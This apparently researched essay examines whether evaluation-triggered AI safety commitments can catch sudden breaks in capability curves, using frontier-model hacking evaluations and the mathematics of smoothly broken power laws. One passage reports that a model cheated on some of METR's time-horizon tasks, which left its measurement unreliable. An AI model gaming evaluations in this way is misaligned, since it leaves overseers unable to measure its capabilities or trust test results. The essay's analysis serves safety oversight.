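# Can safety commitments triggered by evaluations anticipate breaks in AI capability curves?

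## Capability curves, breaks and commitments to act on evaluations

An AI safety framework is a developer's policy for handling the gravest risks from its own models. Several of the best-known frameworks contain an evaluation-triggered commitment, under which the developer may keep training more capable models until a test shows that a dangerous ability is present or near, and must then add safeguards or halt. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. The commitment protects people only if the test comes before the danger. Whether it does depends on the shape of the capability curve, which plots models' scores on some measure against training resources or time.

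### Two models eight weeks apart

In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's framework has two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks of every severity. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), staff tested whether Sol was Critical by running it for days at a time against widely used, hardened software, including browsers. Sol found credible flaws and in some cases gained partial control of the program it was attacking, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI took this as evidence that the model was High but not Critical.

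Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical for its next model, Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had concluded that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with Sol. On an internal set of 22 targets, Astra broke ten and Sol broke one. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had both models attack real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges while Sol solved 34. OpenAI's experts then watched Astra work without giving it hints. It built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, took 12 more to adapt the attack to the official release, and separately broke a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

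The comparison is imperfect. OpenAI had by then retired the test that cleared Sol in July, so the two models have no shared score on it. Sol's result with Irregular also changed, from 19 of 197 challenges in the July card to 34 of 226 in the September card. Irregular saw no successful attack by Astra on fully hardened targets. Neither card's account of training gives a figure for computing power, so the jump can't be plotted against it. Still, Sol tested below the threshold and its successor, Astra, tested above it eight weeks later.

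Anthropic had a similar experience in the spring. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company's earlier model, Opus 4.6, turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits, although it had not been trained specifically to do this. The count slightly overstates the model's range, since nearly every success in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview relied on the same two bugs. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In July OpenAI wrote much the same of Sol, adding that this advantage for defenders might narrow. Although both statements described the tested model fairly, they were a poor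 guide to what the next model could do.

If no one could have predicted the change from earlier scores, a developer needs to know how far apart it can safely space its tests and how early the alarm has to go off.

### Compute, power laws and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train and has 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network.

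Developers also find methods that get more out of each operation, and effective compute is meant to put both kinds of growth on one scale. If a new method needs *C* operations to reach a result and an older reference method needs *k* times as many, the new model's effective compute is *kC*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute required for a fixed result halves about every eight months, so *k* grows about 2.8-fold a year. Compute budgets for notable models have grown 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). Multiplying the two rates gives nearly twelvefold annual growth in effective compute.

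That multiplication uses the same *k* for models of all sizes, but *k* probably varies with size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments and calculations in which the measured gain depended strongly on the amount of compute and the choice of reference method. Some gains that seemed to come from a steady stream of new inventions may instead come from old ones that help more at larger scale. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, still uses effective compute, but cautions that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they make new abilities possible, and a single number cannot separate these two effects. Any rule that spaces out tests by effective compute is subject to this uncertainty.

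The simplest capability curve is a power law, *y* = *ax*ᵇ, where *x* is compute, *y* is the score, and *a* and *b* are constants. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log *y* = log *a* + *b* log *x*, so a power law is a straight line with slope *b* on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the score by the same factor. With *b* = −0.05, for example, a tenfold increase cuts *y* by about 11 percent, whether compute rises from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP or from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵. This regularity makes it tempting to extrapolate, or predict scores at larger scales than any in the data, by extending the line.

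Extrapolation works best for test loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, and the loss is large when it gave a low probability to the piece that came next. Test loss is the average loss over text that the model did not see in training. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which test loss curves held across more than seven orders of magnitude. Scores on particular tasks are less predictable, largely because of what each number averages. Test loss combines a huge number of predictions about every sort of text, each of which can improve very slightly, so a sudden gain on one narrow skill barely changes the average. A task score isolates that skill. It also often counts only complete successes, so a model can come much closer to the right answer without gaining a point.

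Wei and colleagues examined six tasks where small models scored no better than chance. They found that loss on the correct answers was already improving at those sizes, even though the scores were flat. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

### Breaks and inflection points

A break is a point where a capability curve changes from one power-law slope to another on logarithmic axes or, when the horizontal axis is time, from one growth rate to another. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) gives a formula that joins power-law segments smoothly. An inflection point, by contrast, is where a curve on ordinary axes starts bending the other way. Suppose a score grows as the square of compute up to 4 units, as the cube from 4 to 16, and as the square root after that. The curve has breaks at 4 and 16 units but an inflection point only at 16, where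 it changes from bending upward to bending downward.

| Compute | Score | Factor per doubling of compute | Points per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 4 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 to 4 | 4 to 16 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 to 8 | 16 to 128 | 8 | 28 |
| 8 to 16 | 128 to 1,024 | 8 | 112 |
| 16 to 64 | 1,024 to 2,048 | 1.4 | 21 |
| 64 to 256 | 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.4 | 11 |

The third column shows the breaks, at 4 and at 16, where the factor changes. The last column shows how the curve bends on ordinary axes. Each added unit of compute yields a larger gain than the one before until 16, including across the break at 4, and a smaller gain after that. So 16 is both a break and an inflection point, while 4 is only a break. Someone watching an ordinary plot for a change of bend would miss the break at 4, which is the one that matters for safety because growth speeds up there.

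Confusing the two also leads to a poor choice of formula. The simplest power-law formulas have no inflection point, but *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that many real curves start out flat and only gradually begin to follow a power law.

Suppose a developer tests at 1, 2 and 4 units and gets scores of 1, 4 and 16. On a log-log plot, these points lie exactly on a straight line, which predicts a score of 64 at 8 units. The true score is 128. The first three scores show no sign of this because the example assumes a perfectly sharp break. A gentler break starts to bend the curve before it arrives, which leaves some room for warning.

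### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded that no one could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. In their typical plot, performance stays near the level of random guessing over a long range of compute and then climbs. On simple addition, subtraction and multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of compute before rising sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Google's LaMDA models showed the same pattern, with the rise at about 10²³ FLOP.

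The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model understands what words mean in a sentence. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or its training objective was the cause, and they proposed building a different kind of model. Google then scaled up PaLM, a model of much the same design, to 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it beat chance without the proposed changes. GPT-3's developers had mistaken a flat stretch of the curve for a limit of the method.

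The definition of emergence is loose because it depends on which models happen to exist. The PaLM models on either side of the jump differed in compute by roughly a factor of ten, and without a model in between, a sudden break can't be distinguished from a steep but continuous rise. Wei and colleagues also point out that better training data can make an ability appear in smaller models. Researchers have since argued over whether emergence is a property of the models or a result of how they are scored.

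### Threshold, evaluation, action

In the simplest evaluation-triggered commitment, a developer promises to do *A* before going further if evaluation *E* indicates that a model has reached or is near threshold *T*. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, called these "conditional, or if-then, commitments" and explained that it chose them in 2023 because it wanted rules for risks that did not exist yet but could appear fast. The advantage of a conditional rule is that people can agree on what to do when a danger arrives without agreeing on when it will arrive.

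For Astra, the threshold was OpenAI's definition of Critical, and the evaluation combined benchmarks with expert trials. OpenAI acted as soon as it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, without waiting for a verdict. It extended monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, paused internal uses that fell short of new security controls, and delayed parts of the model's development and release. This counts in favour of the approach, because OpenAI acted on suspicion and before the public had access. But a test on a finished or half-finished model comes too late to protect the work that produced it, and the pause means that staff had been using Astra under weaker controls than OpenAI now thought it needed.

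The made-up numbers above illustrate the premise about the curve. Suppose the alarm is set at a score of 20, danger begins at 100, and the developer tests at every doubling of compute. At 4 units the model scores 16 and passes. Had the old slope continued, the next model would have scored 64, setting off the alarm while still below the danger level. Instead it scores 128, so the developer has a dangerous model despite having kept every promise. To prevent this, the developer must test more often, set the alarm lower, or know about the break beforehand.

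### Forecasting, recognising and measuring

Knowing about a break can mean different things, and arguments about safety frameworks often run them together.

Forecasting a break means predicting, from earlier data alone, where it will come and how steep the curve will be afterwards. To do this, OpenAI would have had to estimate in early July, from Sol and its predecessors, what Astra would be able to do.

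Recognising a break means showing that a bend already in the curve is more than noise. Two analyses looked for a break at Mythos Preview, and both were possible only once the model existed. Anthropic staff combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index, fitted two straight lines to the index over time, and found the later line between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where they joined the lines. They said they did not know whether the steeper trend would last. In June, two months after the launch, the research group Epoch AI reached a compatible result from public evidence on hacking alone. Its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) places the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 percent interval of three to thirteen months.

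Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold doesn't require a capability curve, and whether the curve has a break doesn't determine the result. Anthropic found an upward bend and still judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. A curve without a break will still eventually cross every threshold in its path, and the crossing may be hard to detect. Anthropic has described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests are too weak to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could resolve more of this uncertainty, but by the time one ends, stronger models are available.

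The tasks are logically separate, but in practice evaluators use the results of one to do another. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, tried to measure Sol's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Sol had cheated on some of the tasks, and excluding those attempts left METR without data for several of the most informative long tasks. Its estimate was 71 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and METR did not regard the figure as a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research work, based partly on other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Using the trend was sensible, but a trend can substitute for a measurement only if the curve has not broken.

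## The smoothly broken power law and how it is fitted

The made-up curve in the previous section changed slope abruptly at 4 units and again at 16. Real curves have rounded corners, so a formula for them needs a constant for how rounded each corner is. Astrophysicists have long used such a formula, the smoothly broken power law, and *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* brought it to machine learning as a general description of capability curves. For a curve with *n* breaks it is

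y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · Π (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

The sign Π means that one multiplies together one bracket for each break, from *i* = 1 to *n*. Here *x* is the quantity that grows, such as compute or the number of training examples, and *y* is usually an error, so lower is better. The constants have these meanings:

- *a* is the level that *y* approaches however large *x* becomes, for example an error that no amount of training removes.
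- *b* sets the height of the curve.
- *c*₀ is the slope of the first segment on a log-log plot, with the sign reversed, so that a falling error has a positive *c*₀. If the smallest models merely guess, *c*₀ is zero and *a* + *b* is the error of guessing.
- *cᵢ* is the change of slope at break *i*.
- *dᵢ* is the value of *x* at which break *i* occurs.
- *fᵢ* is the sharpness of break *i*. A smaller value means a narrower transition.

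The previous section's curve has *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c*₀ = −2. Its first break has *c*₁ = −1 at *d*₁ = 4, and its second has *c*₂ = 2.5 at *d*₂ = 16. Both values of *f* are close to zero. The score rises over the first two segments, so their slopes are negative in this notation. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with one break has six and a curve with two has nine.

### Why each break adds one term

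The formula is easier to understand after taking natural logarithms. Set *a* to zero and write *z* for log *x*:

log y = log b − c₀·z − Σ cᵢ·fᵢ · log(1 + e^((z − log dᵢ)/fᵢ))

The first two terms form a straight line. Each break adds one term built on the softplus function, log(1 + eᵘ). When *u* is far below zero, eᵘ is close to zero, so softplus is close to log 1, which is zero. When *u* is far above zero, the 1 is negligible and softplus is close to *u*.

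So well before a break its term is zero, and the curve follows the old line. Well after it, the term is −cᵢ·fᵢ·(z − log dᵢ)/fᵢ. The two *f*s cancel, leaving −cᵢ·(z − log dᵢ), a second straight line that starts at the break and changes the slope by *cᵢ*. Sharpness affects only the stretch in between. The slope completes the middle 80 percent of its change while *x* grows by a factor of 81 to the power *f*. With *f* = 0.1 that is a factor of about 1.6, and with *f* = 2 it is about 6,600. (If *a* is not zero, all of this applies to *y* − *a*.)

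### A worked example

Suppose a task has ten possible answers, so a model that guesses has an error of 90 percent. Let the break come at 10²² FLOP, and let the error afterwards fall with the square root of compute. Then *a* = 0, *b* = 0.9, *c*₀ = 0, *c*₁ = 0.5 and *d*₁ = 10²², and the formula becomes

y = 0.9 · (1 + (x/10²²)^(1/f))^(−0.5·f)

| Compute (FLOP) | Error with a sharp break (*f* = 0.1) | Error with a smooth break (*f* = 2) |
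|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 90.0% | 81.8% |
| 10²¹ | 90.0% | 68.4% |
| 10²² (the break) | 86.9% | 45.0% |
| 10²³ | 28.5% | 21.6% |
| 10²⁴ | 9.0% | 8.2% |

At 10²⁰ FLOP, *x* is a hundredth of *d*₁. In the sharp case the bracket is 1 plus 0.01 to the tenth power, which is almost exactly 1, so the error is still 0.9, the same as guessing. In the smooth case the bracket is 1 plus the square root of 0.01, or 1.1, so the error is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. At the break the bracket equals 2 in both cases, but the exponent applied to it differs, so the error has fallen by about 3 percent in the sharp case and by half in the smooth case. By 10²⁴ FLOP the two curves are nearly equal again.

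A developer testing at 10²¹ FLOP would therefore see no progress on the sharp curve and a good deal on the smooth one. On linear axes, the sharp curve also has an inflection point just past the break. The smooth curve has none because, from the start, each added unit of compute yields less improvement than the one before.

### What older formulas leave out

Most earlier work used one of three formulas. The first is the plain power law, which for a falling error is *y* = *ax*⁻ᵇ, with *a* and *b* positive. The second adds a constant for the floor. The third also shifts the curve by adding a constant to *x* before raising it to a power.

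The plain law has first derivative −ab·x^(−b−1) and second derivative ab(b+1)·x^(−b−2). Neither can reach zero for positive *x*, so neither can change sign. An error that falls anywhere must therefore fall everywhere, and more and more slowly as *x* grows. This rules out both an inflection point on linear axes and a curve that goes up and then down. Adding a floor moves the curve up and shifting *x* moves it sideways, but neither changes its shape. The same conclusion holds for a variant that adds the constant to 1/*x* instead.

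Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai proposed a fourth formula in 2022 for curves that start flat:

(y − ε∞)/(ε₀ − y)^α = b·x^c

Here ε₀ is the error of guessing, ε∞ is the floor and *c* is negative. When *x* is small, the right-hand side is huge, so *y* is close to ε₀. As *x* grows, *y* falls towards the floor. One setting of the constants gives *y* = 1/4 + 1/(2(1 + *x*²)), which has an inflection point at *x* ≈ 0.58. But the formula can't produce a curve that goes up and then down, because such a curve passes through some values of *y* twice and the formula assigns exactly one *x* to each.

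In double descent, a model's error falls as the model grows, rises for a while and then falls again. The broken power law can fit this curve with two breaks, one that turns the slope upward and one that turns it downward again.

### Fitting the constants

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* describes a fit in two stages. A grid search tries many combinations of values for the constants and keeps the one closest to the data. Nonlinear least squares then starts from that combination and adjusts all the constants together, in small steps, until the squared error stops shrinking. The first stage matters because the second can stop at a mediocre fit if it starts from a poor combination. The grid search also takes a lot of computation. With ten candidate values for each constant, there are a million combinations to try for a curve with one break and a billion for a curve with two.

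Both stages compare log(*y* + 1) with its predicted value, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero. For small error rates, log(*y* + 1) is almost equal to *y*, so the fit minimises absolute differences. The researchers later scored their extrapolations on relative differences, however.

The number of breaks can't be chosen by how closely the curve fits the points, because adding breaks always improves that fit. The recommended method is to set aside the few points with the largest *x*, fit the rest with different numbers of breaks, and keep the number that best predicts the points set aside. This imitates the real task of predicting at larger scales. The same check can be used to decide whether to crop the data, which means discarding early points. If a curve has a sharp early break and a gentle later one, points before the first break may be useless for extrapolation, and a one-break fit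 to the remaining points may predict better. Early points are not always useless, though. In some of the paper's examples, only one fitted point lies beyond the last break, and a single point can't determine a slope, so the fit must also use earlier points to estimate it.

These choices can change the result considerably. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* compares four versions of the fit, because the original code had no instructions for choosing the number of breaks or the crop, and a request for them went unanswered. On double descent curves, the worst version had 2.6 times the error of the best. Cropping was meant to reduce the error but raised it by about a third or more on image tasks.

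*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) simplifies the procedure, using a one-break fit to find where a language model's loss begins to fall more slowly during training. To make the fit stable, the researchers set *a* to zero, fitted evenly spaced points on logarithmic axes, and replaced the grid search with estimated starting values. They concluded that the formula reliably measures this slowdown, but the break was already in the data they fitted.

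### The comparison with older formulas

The original test of the broken power law used a public set of capability curves from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Each of the 72 vision curves shows how the error of one of six image networks changes as its training set grows. The error is measured on one of four recognition tasks, after the network has seen 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples. Of the 20 language curves, ten are for question-and-answer style tasks, five for the loss of language models and five for translation. Each formula was fitted to the errors at smaller training sets and used to predict those at larger ones. The researchers fitted the broken power law themselves and obtained the older formulas' results from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. The score is the root mean squared log error, where 0.04 means predictions were typically off by about 4 percent.

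The broken power law extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 vision curves (69 percent). The 2022 formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues was second, extrapolating best on ten. The broken power law was also best on 15 of the 20 language curves (75 percent), and no other formula was best on more than two.

The number of wins does not show how much the margins varied. For a large network with ten examples on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, the broken power law had an error of 0.007 and its closest rival had an error of 0.031. For a different network on another task, Caltech101, the broken power law had an error of 0.204, and a plain power law did better, at 0.135.

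A larger reservation is that, unless marked otherwise, every plot in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* includes the region around a break among the points used for fitting. The comparison therefore mostly measured how well a formula extrapolates once a break has begun to show. In the paper's experiment on four-digit addition, extrapolation worked only when the fit included points from beyond the break. Within that limit, the formula can extrapolate a long way, in one case to held-out points more than 100,000 times beyond the largest fitted one. But a safety framework needs warning of a break that has not yet appeared in its data, and a high win rate in this comparison is weak evidence that the formula can provide it.

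### Can the formula fit anything?

A broken power law with enough segments can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit by itself proves very little. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges this, but argues that the evidence comes from extrapolating to points not used in the fit, and that few breaks are usually enough.

In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended the formula to several inputs at once, such as model size and training steps. They point out that the logarithm of a broken power law is a small neural network, with one softplus unit per break plus a straight line. A known theorem therefore guarantees that a broken power law with enough breaks can approximate any continuous positive curve as closely as desired over a bounded range.

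They also compared four formulas that are equally flexible in this sense and found that some extrapolated better than others. Their new formula did best on 14 of 23 vision tasks and 8 of 9 language tasks. The old formula, extended to several inputs, did best on two vision tasks and no language tasks. A formula's assumptions about the shape of a curve therefore affect its forecasts, even when another formula could in principle produce the same curve.

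This answers the charge that the formula is empty, but overfitting remains a danger when data are scarce. One of the original extrapolations fitted a curve with six constants to results from seven GPT-3 model sizes. The curve predicted the result for the eighth size well, but the researchers chose this case because results varied little at random between runs, and they say that many other tasks would need considerably more points. They also thought it fairly likely that some variant of the smoothly broken power law is the "true" form of scaling, but no smooth curve could refute that as long as the number of breaks can be chosen freely.

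*Broken neural scaling laws in materials science* (2026) makes a fairer comparison of four formulas by using the Akaike information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises each added constant. A one-break power law best described how error fell with more data, but a power law with a floor better described how it fell with model size. Both formulas have three constants in this comparison, so the choice between them depended only on closeness of fit.

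### Later tests

The Korean and German team refitted all five formulas in 2025, on the original curves and on new ones. They also trained a neural network on 1.6 million synthetic curves, many with random breaks, to extrapolate directly. The table gives each method's average error.

| Method | Image tasks | Language tasks | Training curves of language models | Double descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
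| Plain power law | 0.1046 | 0.0593 | 0.0732 | 0.1140 |
| Power law plus constant | 0.0823 | 0.0367 | 0.0545 | 0.1140 |
| Shifted power law | 0.0615 | 0.0367 | 0.0837 | 0.1333 |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | 0.0415 | 0.0249 | 0.0410 | 0.0910 |
| Broken power law | 0.0406 | 0.0223 | 0.0998 | 0.0468 |
| Network trained on synthetic curves | 0.0280 | 0.0194 | 0.0271 | 0.0335 |

The broken power law now barely beat the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues on average error for image tasks, where it had won on 50 of 72 curves in the original comparison. It did far better on double descent than the other formulas, none of which can express it. On 192 training curves of language models, it came last, behind even the plain power law.

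Including breaks is probably not the cause of that. When the team removed breaks from the synthetic curves, their network's error on the same 192 curves rose from 0.027 to 0.032. The problem seems to be estimating so many constants afresh from each short curve. Fitting a formula this way also uses no information about how curves usually behave, so if the data stop while a double descent curve is rising, the fitted broken power law keeps rising forever.

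*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested the formula on language models' accuracy at multiple-choice tasks. The formula was given the model's true future loss as *x*, which made prediction easier. Even so, it beat a simple S-shaped curve on only four of ten tasks, and a neural network trained on earlier models' results beat it on nine. The formula and the S-shaped curve both had about four times as much error on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar models. A developer whose next model has a new design should therefore not expect constants fitted to the old one to carry over.

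Some curves may bend without a distinct corner. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models to predict what a robot's cameras would see next. They fitted four formulas to models of up to 2 billion parameters and extrapolated to models of 4 and 8 billion. On real-robot data, a one-break power law had half the error of a power law with a floor (0.0010 against 0.0020). A formula whose slope changes steadily with the logarithm of compute had an error of 0.0006, with four constants instead of six. The ranking was the same in simulation. The researchers chose the best formula by its error on the two largest models, which biases the comparison slightly in its favour. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula for accuracy with only two constants, which produces an S-shaped curve with no break.

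The later finding most useful for safety may be about sharpness. Caballero and colleagues observed that whenever a curve turned from falling to rising, or entered or left a flat stretch, *f* did not seem to vary freely. The turn always looked like the sum of two simpler terms, which in the notation above makes *f* equal to 1 divided by the size of the slope change. The smooth curve in the worked example fits this rule, since its slope changes by 0.5 and its *f* is 2. The sharp curve does not, because *f* = 0.1 would require a slope change of 10, with the error falling about a thousandfold with each doubling of compute. Under the rule, a curve could leave a flat stretch abruptly only by becoming extremely steep. The rule is an unproven empirical regularity, and it does not cover a break between two segments that slope in the same direction, where *f* can still vary freely.

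## What data from before a break reveal about it

The smoothly broken power law gives the exact size of the early bend that could warn a developer of a break. Take a falling error curve with one break and no floor, so that *a* = 0. The break puts log *y* below the old straight line by

c₁·f₁·log(1 + (x/d₁)^(1/f₁))

Well before the break, (x/d₁)^(1/f₁) is a small number, and log(1 + *u*) is close to *u* when *u* is small. The gap is therefore about

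c₁·f₁·(x/d₁)^(1/f₁)

This gap is the only trace of the break in scores from before it. How quickly the gap shrinks with distance from the break depends on *f*. Each halving of *x* reduces the gap to half its size if *f* = 1, to about a tenth if *f* = 0.3, and to about a thousandth if *f* = 0.1.

### How many runs it takes

Suppose a developer tests at half the scale of the break, and the break changes the slope by 1 (*c*₁ = 1). Suppose also that the developer knows the first segment exactly, and that random differences between runs shift each log score by about 0.02, or 2 percent. Averaging *n* runs reduces the standard error, the typical random error of the average, to 0.02/√*n*. For the gap to be at least two standard errors, *n* must be at least (0.04/gap)².

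| Sharpness *f* | Gap at half the break's scale | Runs needed there | Runs needed at a quarter of the break's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.028 | 2 | 186 |
| 0.2 | 0.0062 | 43 | 42,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.000098 | 168,000 | 176 billion |

Two standard errors is a lenient requirement. If the developer acts only when the measured gap reaches two standard errors, and the true gap is exactly that large, random error will cause the developer to miss it half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about twice as many runs.

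If *x* is training compute, two runs at half the break's scale use as much compute as one run at the break. With *f* = 0.2, the 43 runs use as much compute as 21 models at the break. A developer that only wanted to know where the curve goes would do better to train the larger model. Using smaller runs to look for a sharp break makes sense only if the aim is to learn about the larger model without creating it.

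Caballero and colleagues' rule sets *f* to 1 divided by the slope change whenever a curve leaves a flat stretch. If the rule holds, these breaks would be much easier to see, because the gap becomes log(1 + (x/d₁)^c₁). With a slope change of 1, the gap at a tenth of the break's scale is already 0.095, nearly five times the noise of a single run. At half the break's scale, two runs are enough to detect a break with a slope change of 5, but a slope change of 10 takes about 1,700. So under the rule, an ability that starts from guessing should usually give some warning unless it rises extremely steeply. The rule doesn't support that conclusion when a model already has some of the ability and its progress suddenly speeds up.

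### Why real data reveal less

In the example, the developer knew the first segment exactly. But a real developer has to estimate its height and slope from the same runs, and the fitted line tilts to match much of the bend, which makes the bend harder to see. Suppose there are runs at five scales, each double the one before, ending at half the break's scale. With *f* = 0.3, seeing the bend now takes six or seven runs at each scale, instead of two runs at the largest. With *f* = 0.2, it takes about 113 runs at each scale. Both figures hold only if the developer knows exactly what shape of bend to look for.

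An unknown error floor makes a coming break harder to detect. The curve flattens as the error falls toward its floor, while a coming break of the dangerous kind steepens it. The two effects can partly cancel, leaving a line that looks straight. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that estimating the floor adds uncertainty entangled with the estimates of height and slope. Changes in the training method or data can also move the curve itself, and repeating runs with new random seeds does not average out these shifts.

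*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* also reports that scores generally varied more between random seeds when the researchers scaled the number of parameters than when they scaled, for example, the training set. This noise matters most for the largest model, because a developer can repeat a small run hundreds of times but usually trains its largest model only once.

Fitting the curve magnifies any noise left in the scores. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) discusses curves that are sums of several power laws. Over a narrow range of small models, power laws with similar exponents look almost the same, so many different mixtures fit about equally well. Small errors in the scores then greatly change the estimated mixture, and therefore the extrapolation.

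Even when nobody is looking for a break, fits that match the existing data almost equally well can give very different forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) studied the most widely used formula for language-model loss, which has a floor, one power law for model size and another for the amount of data. Researchers usually fit it by starting from many combinations of its five constants, improving each one and reporting the best result. On synthetic data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits with errors within 1 percent of the lowest possible. At 300 times the training range, the two fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75.

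They also examined four real datasets from earlier publications. Among fits that matched the data at least as well as the usual procedure's answer, predictions of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some of this spread came from poor optimisation, since the usual answer's fitting error was 2 to 180 percent above the minimum, but the synthetic example shows that better optimisation does not remove the problem. A formula with breaks has more constants to estimate, so its forecasts should be at least as uncertain.

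### A small break nearby or a large one far away

Even a developer who could measure the early bend precisely could not determine the size and location of the break from it. The approximate gap has the form *Kx*ᵖ, where *p* = 1/*f*₁ and *K* = c₁·f₁·d₁^(−1/f₁). Good data can determine *K* and *p*, but the break has three unknown constants. The exponent *p* gives the sharpness *f*₁, and *K* then fixes only a combination of the slope change *c*₁ and the location *d*₁. A larger break further away can therefore produce the same early bend as a smaller one nearby.

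With *f* = 0.3, doubling the distance to the break shrinks the gap as much as dividing the slope change by ten, so a break twice as far away with ten times the slope change looks the same. In the table below, the developer's largest model is at 1 unit of compute. One possible break is at 2 units with a slope change of 1, and the other is at 4 units with a slope change of about 10. Each entry is the error as a share of the old straight line's prediction.

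| Compute | Break at 2 units | Break at 4 units, ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (largest model so far) | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| 2 | 81% | 75% |
| 4 | 49% | 12% |
| 8 | 25% | 0.07% |

At 1 unit, the two cases differ by about 0.1 percent. Two runs are enough to detect that the curve bends, but telling the two cases apart takes about 1,000 runs at that scale. By 8 units, the error in one case is about 360 times the error in the other.

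For a sharper break, with *f* = 0.1, doubling the distance offsets a thousandfold increase in size. If the developer can limit the size to a tenfold range on other grounds, the early bend fixes the location to within a factor of about 1.26, compared with 2 for *f* = 0.3. Data from before a sharp break therefore constrain its location better than its size. A developer could in principle use them to decide when to test, though not to predict how capable the next model would be. However, the signal of such a break is usually too weak to detect.

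### The four-digit addition experiment

An experiment in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* shows how close to a break the data must come to reveal it. The researchers trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add four-digit numbers. They varied the number of training examples from 144 to 1,008 and averaged more than 1,000 runs with different random seeds at each size. This made the random error more than 30 times smaller than that of a single run.

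At around 415 training examples, the curve changed to a steeper power law. The fitted formula predicted the rest of the curve accurately only when the fit included some points from training sets of at least 720 examples, about 1.7 times the size at the break. The trade-off described above probably explains this, since data that barely reach the new segment leave its slope uncertain.

To test whether even more seeds would help, the researchers then replaced the measured scores with values calculated from the fitted formula, which have no random error. The fit still needed points up to at least 415 examples, so removing the noise lowered the requirement to the break but not below it.

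Few frontier developers could match these conditions. Each training run took less than two hours on a single processor, which made 1,000 repeats feasible. Individual runs may also split into successes and failures, so a single large model's result may not be close to the average across runs.

The paper draws three implications:

1. If a curve has sufficiently sharp breaks, perfect extrapolation requires data up to some minimum scale, even with infinitely many runs.
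2. If a further sharp break lies far enough beyond the largest fitted point, there is currently no way to extrapolate past it.
3. If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitted point, the points before it are often useless for extrapolation.

The second is the most important for a safety framework because it means that a good record of extrapolation so far does not protect against the next break. Ethan Caballero, who led the work, later wrote that the formula can predict where the next break will occur if that break's *f* is large enough, but that this takes a very large number of seeds. He wrote that it cannot do so if *f* is small enough. This agrees with the run counts above.

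In 2026 Caballero and colleagues found a similar limit when several quantities grow at once. They tested sparse parity, a task in which a network must work out whether the number of ones among four hidden positions in a 40-bit string is odd or even. The task is known for showing no visible progress during the first few hundred training steps. They varied network size and the number of steps together, so a break was a line on a plot of the two quantities instead of a single point. In a noiseless simulation, they could extrapolate past a break only if the region covered by the fitted points came close enough to that line.

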